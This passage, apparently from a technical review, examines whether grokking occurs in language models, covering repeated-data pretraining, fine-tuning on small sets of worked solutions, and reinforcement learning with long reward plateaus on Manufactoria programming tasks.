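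The probable reason is that a diffusion model rarely gets the same prediction task twice. It hides a different random set of tokens each time a passage comes up, and a passage of L tokens allows 2^L such sets, which makes memorization harder. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found that the random masking of input tokens is the main cause of the advantage. It also reports that autoregressive models can match diffusion models, and sometimes beat them, with suitable dropout and weight decay. In experiments by Ni and colleagues, however, noise in the inputs or parameters helped autoregressive models but did not close the gap.

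### Rising loss together with rising accuracy

Ni and colleagues report that benchmark accuracy can hold up or improve while validation loss rises. This isn't clear evidence of grokking, even though the model appears to overfit while becoming more capable, because loss and accuracy measure different things. Accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark depends only on which answer the model gives the highest probability, whereas the loss also depends on how confident the model is and rises sharply when it is confidently wrong.

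Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 at every position, for a loss of 1.61 nats. After more epochs, it gives the correct token 0.6 at eight out of ten positions and 0.001 at the other two. The loss is now

0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 6.91 ≈ 1.79

The loss has risen, although the correct token is now certain to be the model's top prediction at eight out of ten positions. The model has become more confident, which improves its accuracy but worsens its loss. This can happen without a memorization stage coming to an end.

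A true delay must appear in a single measure, as it did in validation accuracy in the original grokking experiment. Ni and colleagues instead describe scores that improved as training continued. Their 1-billion-parameter diffusion model reached about 56% on HellaSwag and about 33% on MMLU after 480 epochs. Random guessing gives 25% on both, so the MMLU score is only modestly above chance.

Their validation loss is also a weak test of generalization because they trained most of the models on Nemotron-CC, a web collection, but measured validation loss on a different corpus, C4. When they compared three levels of training-text quality, the medium level led to the lowest validation loss, although better text led to higher benchmark scores. Kim and colleagues took their validation text from the same source as their training text, and their models with lower validation loss also made fewer errors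 on benchmarks.

### Contests with a fixed amount of text

Two contests encourage researchers to get as much as possible out of a small corpus. The BabyLM challenge limits training text to 100 million words, roughly as much language as a child encounters, and compares models on benchmarks that include BLiMP. NanoGPT Slowrun provides 100 million tokens from FineWeb and sets no limit on computation. The entry with the lowest validation loss wins.

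Slowrun entrants can train very large models for as long as they like. SourcePulse's listing of the project, *slowrun*, gives heavily regularized models with 2.7 billion parameters as an example. The organizers' own account, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), reports that an ensemble of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each matched the result that a standard model would need 1 billion tokens to reach. The models in an ensemble are trained separately, and their predictions are averaged.

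Neither contest tests for grokking, because both rank finished models, and a final score does not show whether a model stalled before it improved. The ensemble result also has another explanation, since different models make different errors and averaging cancels some of them. Kim and colleagues found the same benefit on 200 million tokens, where they estimate that the best possible loss is 3.17 nats with ensembles of large models and 3.43 with a single model. Still, if very long training reliably led to a large late improvement, Slowrun would reward any entrant who found it.

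### Could stronger regularization or longer training lead to grokking?

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern (2024) argues that developers could get much better generalization by training models with trillions of parameters on small but diverse and carefully filtered datasets, using very high learning rates that repeatedly rise and fall. The high learning rate should throw the model out of solutions that fit the data narrowly and into one that generalizes, a process he calls catapulting. The model would perform poorly until near the end of training.

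Gwern connects the proposal to grokking, but he expects the model to need relatively few training steps and to memorize little of its data, whereas grokking usually involves extremely long training and memorization. A model that improved late without having fitted its training examples would not meet the first condition for grokking. He thinks the idea is unlikely to be correct but would be very important if it were, and he suggests testing it first on arithmetic and on classifying small images.

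Some of this evidence supports part of his argument. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens, about 140 times the usual ratio of parameters to text, and with strong weight decay it did better than smaller models. Xue and colleagues found that a model with 2.8 billion parameters could outperform smaller ones on only 134 million tokens once they had tuned its dropout. Very large models can therefore learn from little text without overfitting badly. But these gains grew gradually with model size, and neither group reports a sudden improvement.

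The evidence suggests that repeating text helps an autoregressive model up to a point, after which further training harms it. That point depends on the model, the amount of text and the regularization. The first several epochs help considerably, so the claim that repetition only leads to overfitting is too strong. On 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues cut the loss by more than half with more epochs and larger models.

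The experiments might also have ended too early to rule out grokking. Prabhudesai and colleagues' longest runs on 100 million tokens lasted about 153,000 steps, with an average learning rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.1. By the formula that Truong and colleagues fitted to small networks, the squared size of the weights could have shrunk by a factor of only about e^(2 × 0.24 × 153,000 × 1.1 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 2.2 in that time. If it had to fall by a little more than half before a model generalized, even the longest run would have ended just as grokking was due. The formula may not apply to models this large, but by this estimate hundreds of epochs are not necessarily enough for grokking to occur.

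Kim and colleagues' strongest settings are a better test. With a learning rate of 10⁻³ and weight decay of 3.2, the same formula predicts that the squared size halves in about 450 steps, so weight decay probably had time to act. However, they searched for the best settings by making small changes. Such a search would stop at the first minimum and could miss an improvement that came only after hundreds more epochs.

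Even with unlimited training, a repeated corpus cannot lead to the near-perfect generalization seen in modular arithmetic. Half of a division table determines the other half, but a model can't work out the names, facts and turns of phrase in other documents from a corpus of 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues estimate that the best possible loss with 200 million tokens is more than 1.2 nats above the limit for unlimited text, which they put at about 1.9 nats.

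Grokking would be more plausible for a skill with a definite rule, such as arithmetic, but it could easily go unnoticed in the average loss. Researchers could look for it by adding some of Huang and colleagues' modular addition problems to a small corpus, holding out the rest, and training on the whole corpus for hundreds of epochs. They would keep mirrored problems, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, on the same side of the split, and record accuracy on the training and held-out problems at each epoch.

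## Delayed generalization in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning comes closer than pretraining to the conditions under which small networks grok. It trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, narrower dataset, which developers can repeat as often as they like. If the dataset contains a thousand worked solutions of 500 tokens each, and the model's loss on them is 2 nats per token, storing them would take about 1.5 million bits. That is less than a hundredth of a percent of what a model with 7 billion parameters can hold. The model can therefore fit the examples, and researchers can hold back others of the same kind to test it.

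Other aspects of fine-tuning make grokking less likely. The model already has useful internal features, so it may generalize immediately. Most runs also stop after a few epochs. Li and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned OLMoE's checkpoints for three epochs before testing them.

Researchers who report grokking in fine-tuning use the word for different things. Some mean generalization that arrives long after the model has fitted its training set. In reinforcement learning, the word often means that the model earns almost no reward for a long time, then improves rapidly once it begins to find correct solutions. An improvement can also look sudden simply because the score gives no partial credit.

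### Combining two facts

The usual reference point for late generalization is *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts rather than fine-tuning a pretrained model. In its composition task, the network has to chain two facts without writing down the intermediate step. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, it should complete "Barack's wife was born in" with 1964.

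The main run had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, and the network trained on all 40,000 single facts. The training set included no combinations involving the 5% of facts that the researchers call out-of-distribution. They derived combinations from the other 38,000 facts and added about 274,000 of these to the training set, or 7.2 per fact. They then tested the network on combinations it had not seen.

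The network got over 99% of its training examples right after about 14,000 steps, but until then its accuracy on unseen combinations of familiar facts had never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy came close to 100% only after roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many. With 512 examples per step, the network took about 23 epochs to fit its training set and more than 1,100 to generalize. This meets all three conditions for grokking.

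In the second task, comparison, the network learns the values of 20 attributes, such as age, for 1,000 entities, and has to complete statements about which of two entities is younger or older. Here too, it generalized long after fitting its training set.

#### The ratio of combinations to single facts

The delay in the composition task depended on the ratio of combinations to single facts. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen combinations before it finished fitting its training set. Each familiar fact can begin about 19 combinations with other familiar facts, so a ratio of 18 covers nearly all of them, while a ratio of 7.2 covers about 38%. Song and Ye found a similar result on division tables, where grokking disappeared as the training set covered more of the table.

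Wang, Yue and colleagues also varied the number of entities at a fixed ratio of 9. The delay in epochs hardly changed, and they conclude that the distribution of the data, not its amount, determines grokking. But an epoch has more steps when the dataset is larger, so the delay in steps grew with the amount of data. This weakens Lv and colleagues' comparison with their own copying results, in which the number of steps stayed about the same.

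#### How the network combines facts

To find out how the network answers, the researchers replaced individual internal states with those from a slightly different input and checked whether the prediction changed. They also read off which token each internal state most strongly favored. After grokking, the network works in two steps:

1. The lower layers look up the first fact and retrieve the entity that links the two facts, which is Michelle in the example.
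2. The upper layers look up the second fact about that entity.

The network already represented the linking entity when it first fitted its training set, but that representation had little influence on the answer. The network had probably stored an answer for each combination directly. The second lookup then developed gradually during the long delay.

Varma and colleagues' account of circuit efficiency explains why the network switched from storing every answer to doing two lookups. Storing every answer takes 38,000 single facts and 274,000 combinations, about 312,000 items. The two lookups need at most 76,000, because the upper layers keep their own copy of the single facts. Continued training favors the more compact solution, and stronger weight decay shortened the delay. A higher ratio of combinations to single facts increases the number of items needed to store every answer but not the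 limit for the two lookups, so the network should switch sooner.

The need for a second copy also explains why the network never combined unfamiliar facts correctly, even after 2 million training steps. The upper layers learn a fact only if it appears as the second fact in some training combination, and the unfamiliar facts never did. In the comparison task, the network looks up both facts at once in the lower layers, so it doesn't need a second copy, and it handled unfamiliar facts as well. When the researchers made the upper and lower halves of the network share their weights, composition also began to work on unfamiliar facts, though much more slowly than on familiar ones.

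*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) follows up on this result with networks that share weights between layers. Some networks saw certain facts only as single statements during training and generalized to combinations of these facts after a long delay. Others also trained on combinations of the same facts. Within 300,000 steps, the second group retrieved the linking entity whenever they answered correctly, as the grokked networks did, and transferred equally well to new facts. These results suggest that prolonged training does not produce a better method of reasoning, and that a training set with enough combinations can make it unnecessary.

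*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) moves the experiment to questions based on real-world facts, from the 2WikiMultiHopQA dataset. The researchers added training examples to raise the ratio of combinations to single facts, then trained an eight-layer network, again from scratch, for up to about 300,000 steps. They report the best run from three random seeds and note that results varied by 1–2%. These experiments show that grokking can occur with facts as well as with arithmetic, but none of the networks had been pretrained.

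### What pretrained features change

A network's starting features can determine whether generalization is delayed. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a small, weak model until it was somewhat better than chance on a task. They then copied its embeddings, the vectors that represent the inputs, into a larger model and trained it. The larger model generalized without delay on several tasks. A pretrained language model has much better embeddings than such a small model, so fine-tuning it should often avoid the delay too.

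*Convergent Evolution* (2026) offers some evidence from addition. Language models' circular patterns for numbers, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, emerged smoothly from the start of pretraining. The researchers then fine-tuned two pretrained models, each with 300 million parameters, on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The model pretrained on ordinary text learned addition faster than the one pretrained on an altered version that did not produce the full patterns.

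The same researchers also trained transformers only on addition, with two random seeds. On three-digit problems, one network trained with the AdamW optimizer reached 100% training accuracy, and its test accuracy jumped after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens. With the other seed, training accuracy never reached 100% and test accuracy stayed at chance. A single run on three-digit problems could therefore have suggested either that transformers grok addition or that they don't. On nine-digit problems, training and test accuracy rose together. There are about 10¹⁸ of these problems, compared with about a million three-digit ones, so a network can't memorize them all.

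### Repeating a small set of worked solutions

Fine-tuning a pretrained model on the same examples many times can improve it after it has memorized them. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on 200 to 3,200 worked solutions with long chains of reasoning. After 16 epochs, the models' top prediction matched nearly every token of the training solutions, whether there were 200 or 3,200. The training loss approached zero and the validation loss rose substantially, but accuracy on reasoning problems still improved with more epochs. With the same number of updates, repeating 200 solutions led to better reasoning than training once on a larger set.

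The models met the first condition for grokking because they fitted specific examples. But the result doesn't show a delay, because accuracy can improve while the loss rises, as in Ni and colleagues' pretraining runs. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may mainly bring out abilities the model already had. If so, the model would not have moved from memorized answers to a rule, because it had the rule before fine-tuning.

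*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) shows how abruptly an existing ability can reappear. The researchers trained a model on repeated solutions and then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions, which damaged its reasoning. A single update on correct solutions to new problems raised its accuracy from 59.3% to 84.7%. To test whether the model was relearning mathematics, they instead trained it on examples that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. Twenty such updates restored its accuracy just as well. The 25-point jump in one step therefore came from restoring a way of answering, though it could easily look like grokking on a plot of test accuracy alone.

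Hyperfitting means fine-tuning a language model on a tiny dataset until its loss on that data is almost zero. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) describes the benefit as more varied output, and attributes it to an increase in the number of directions that the model's internal representations use. The paper distinguishes hyperfitting from grokking because the improvement comes without grokking's long period of reorganization.

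### Reinforcement learning on one problem

In reinforcement learning, the training set can consist of problems and a way to check the answers. The model writes its own attempts, and a program gives each one a reward, often 1 if correct and 0 if not. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model attempts the same problem several times. Training then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

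Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, which the model attempted 1,024 times at every step. They repeated the experiment with different problems, and in the two cases they examined most closely, training accuracy leveled off before step 100.

The model continued to improve on other problems after that. With one training problem, its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the other, it rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Training on this second problem raised the average from 17.6% to 35.7%, almost the same as the 35.9% reached by training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it.

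These runs come closer to grokking than the other fine-tuning results, since the model had fitted its only training problem and later did better on unseen ones. But its earlier score on unseen problems was not low compared with its final score. If 35.7% was its score at step 2,000, it had already reached about 26% by step 500, so nearly half of the gain had come by then. The benchmarks also contain many types of problem, while the model had trained on only one.

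The model also seems to have had most of the necessary skill already. One of the two problems ends with calculating the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.699. Before any training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of its attempts, although the official answer was 12.8. Training it with only an entropy term, which encourages varied output, and no reward for correct answers raised its score on 500 competition problems by 27.4 points, compared with 37.6 points from training on the best single problem. For some training problems, much of the improvement came from the model learning to format its answers correctly.

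Wang, Yang and colleagues call the pattern post-saturation generalization and distinguish it from grokking. They argue that most of the gain comes from the reward-driven part of the training, whereas grokking depends heavily on regularization. This is a weak reason, since Power and colleagues' original network grokked without weight decay. A better reason is the evidence that the model could already solve much of the mathematics.

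The same pattern didn't appear with larger training sets in this study. With 1,209 problems, training accuracy was still rising after 2,000 steps, while benchmark scores had stopped improving significantly by step 1,000. The model never fully fitted its training set, so it could not show generalization that came after fitting.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares training sets of 8 to 2,048 problems in several subjects, using Qwen and Llama models. On science problems, the gains before the training reward leveled off were similar for all set sizes, but models trained on larger sets improved more afterward. Much of the generalization thus came while the models were still fitting their training problems, even when there were very few. The length of this stage varied by model. With 8 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 330 steps to reach its maximum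 training reward, while Llama models reached theirs quickly.

Training on one problem also works only under certain conditions. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that it worked when the model was already well suited to the subject, as Qwen2.5-7B was to mathematics. On logic puzzles, models quickly learned the training puzzle if they could already solve it sometimes. These models also improved on puzzles of the same type, but not on other types.

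### Long plateaus without reward

The best-known claim of grokking in reinforcement learning concerns problems that the pretrained model cannot solve at all. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) created programming tasks based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the game, so no solutions in it could have appeared in pretraining text. In one group of tasks, called HAS, the model must write a program that accepts every tape containing a given sequence of colors, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

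The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, has 4 billion parameters and solved none of the HAS problems in 128 attempts at each. The researchers trained it on 742 of these problems and kept 100 others for testing. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems.

Training failed when the reward was 1 for a program that passed all its test cases and 0 otherwise. The researchers therefore started with about 100 steps of partial credit, in which the reward was the share of test cases passed, and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The pass rate then rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole group of problems.

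#### Why the reward stays near zero

GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same problem. If all 16 fail, each gets the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures, where each attempt succeeds with probability p:

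q = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

For small p, this is roughly G × p. The table applies the formula to the settings in Sun and colleagues' experiment, assuming all problems are equally hard.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that a group of 16 is informative | Informative groups per step, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 15% | 7 |
| 10% | 81% | 39 |

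At a success rate of 0.01%, the model gets a group of attempts it can learn from about once every 13 steps, compared with about seven per step at a success rate of 1%. Each improvement makes the next one come sooner, so we should expect a long plateau followed by a rapid rise. Sun and colleagues found that the rise came earlier when they stored successful solutions and reused them in later attempts at the same problem, which fits this explanation.

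*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives plateaus of this kind mathematically for a simplified model that learns tasks of increasing length. It adds that some of the early rewards come from lucky guesses, in which a wrong chain of reasoning ends in the right answer. These rewards push training in random directions, so the few rewards the model earns early on may teach it little.

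#### How this differs from grokking

During the plateau, the model failed nearly all of its training problems, so it had not fitted them, and the first condition for grokking does not hold. The jumps that Sun and colleagues plot for several other tasks and models are also in the pass rate on the training problems.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model could already solve some of the 6,000 training problems, which were of six types, so they used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. The training pass rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. At 48 problems per step, the model had gone through the set only 1.6 times by then, so it had little opportunity to memorize the problems. After 300 steps, it solved 70–85% of unseen problems of the same difficulty, with no sign of a gap between training and test pass rates.

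Weight decay can't have caused the delay either. At the learning rate used, 5 × 10⁻⁷, even a weight decay of 0.1 would shrink the weights by only about 0.002% over 450 steps.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) lists three features that lead researchers to call a result more grokking-like: a longer gap between good training and good test performance, near-perfect training performance, and a more abrupt jump in test performance. Sun and colleagues' results have only the abrupt jump, so they are better described as late skill learning. Their finding that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it had never solved before does not depend on whether the results count as grokking.

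Their claim about the timing also rests on few runs. The published settings list a single random seed. The researchers average each test score over four runs, but these appear to be repeated evaluations of the same trained model. They also saw a plateau and jump with a second model, Nemotron-14B, on the HAS problems, and with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on related problems with repeating patterns. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's performance on those related problems collapsed when training continued after the model had succeeded.

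#### All-or-nothing scores

As in Lv and colleagues' copying test, the scoring may make the model's learning look more sudden than it was, because a program that passes 19 of 20 tests gets the same score as one that passes none. The share of tests passed during the 450-step plateau would show whether the model was improving steadily.

However, partial credit alone did not lead the model to complete solutions. When Sun and colleagues rewarded the model only for the share of tests its programs passed, this share stopped rising after about 100 steps, and fewer than 0.01% of the programs passed every test. Passing more tests was partly separate from finding the general method, so all-or-nothing scoring may exaggerate the jump but probably doesn't explain all of it.

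#### Plateaus that do not end

Some plateaus lasted until training stopped. On PREPEND, a harder group of Manufactoria problems, partial credit rose a little and leveled off, and the model never wrote a complete solution. Training on easier problems first didn't always help. The researchers tried two groups of preparatory problems, similar in difficulty, before training on HAS. The model mastered HAS after training on problems that, like HAS, involve recognizing patterns on the tape, but its pass rate on HAS stayed low after training on problems that involve treating the tape as a number.

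*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports similar failures. The model solved no problems in the test set after training with several established methods, including rewards for intermediate steps. It helped to mix in easier problems that the pretrained model could sometimes solve. Longer training alone does not help a model that earns no reward, whereas weight decay can still change a network that has memorized its examples.
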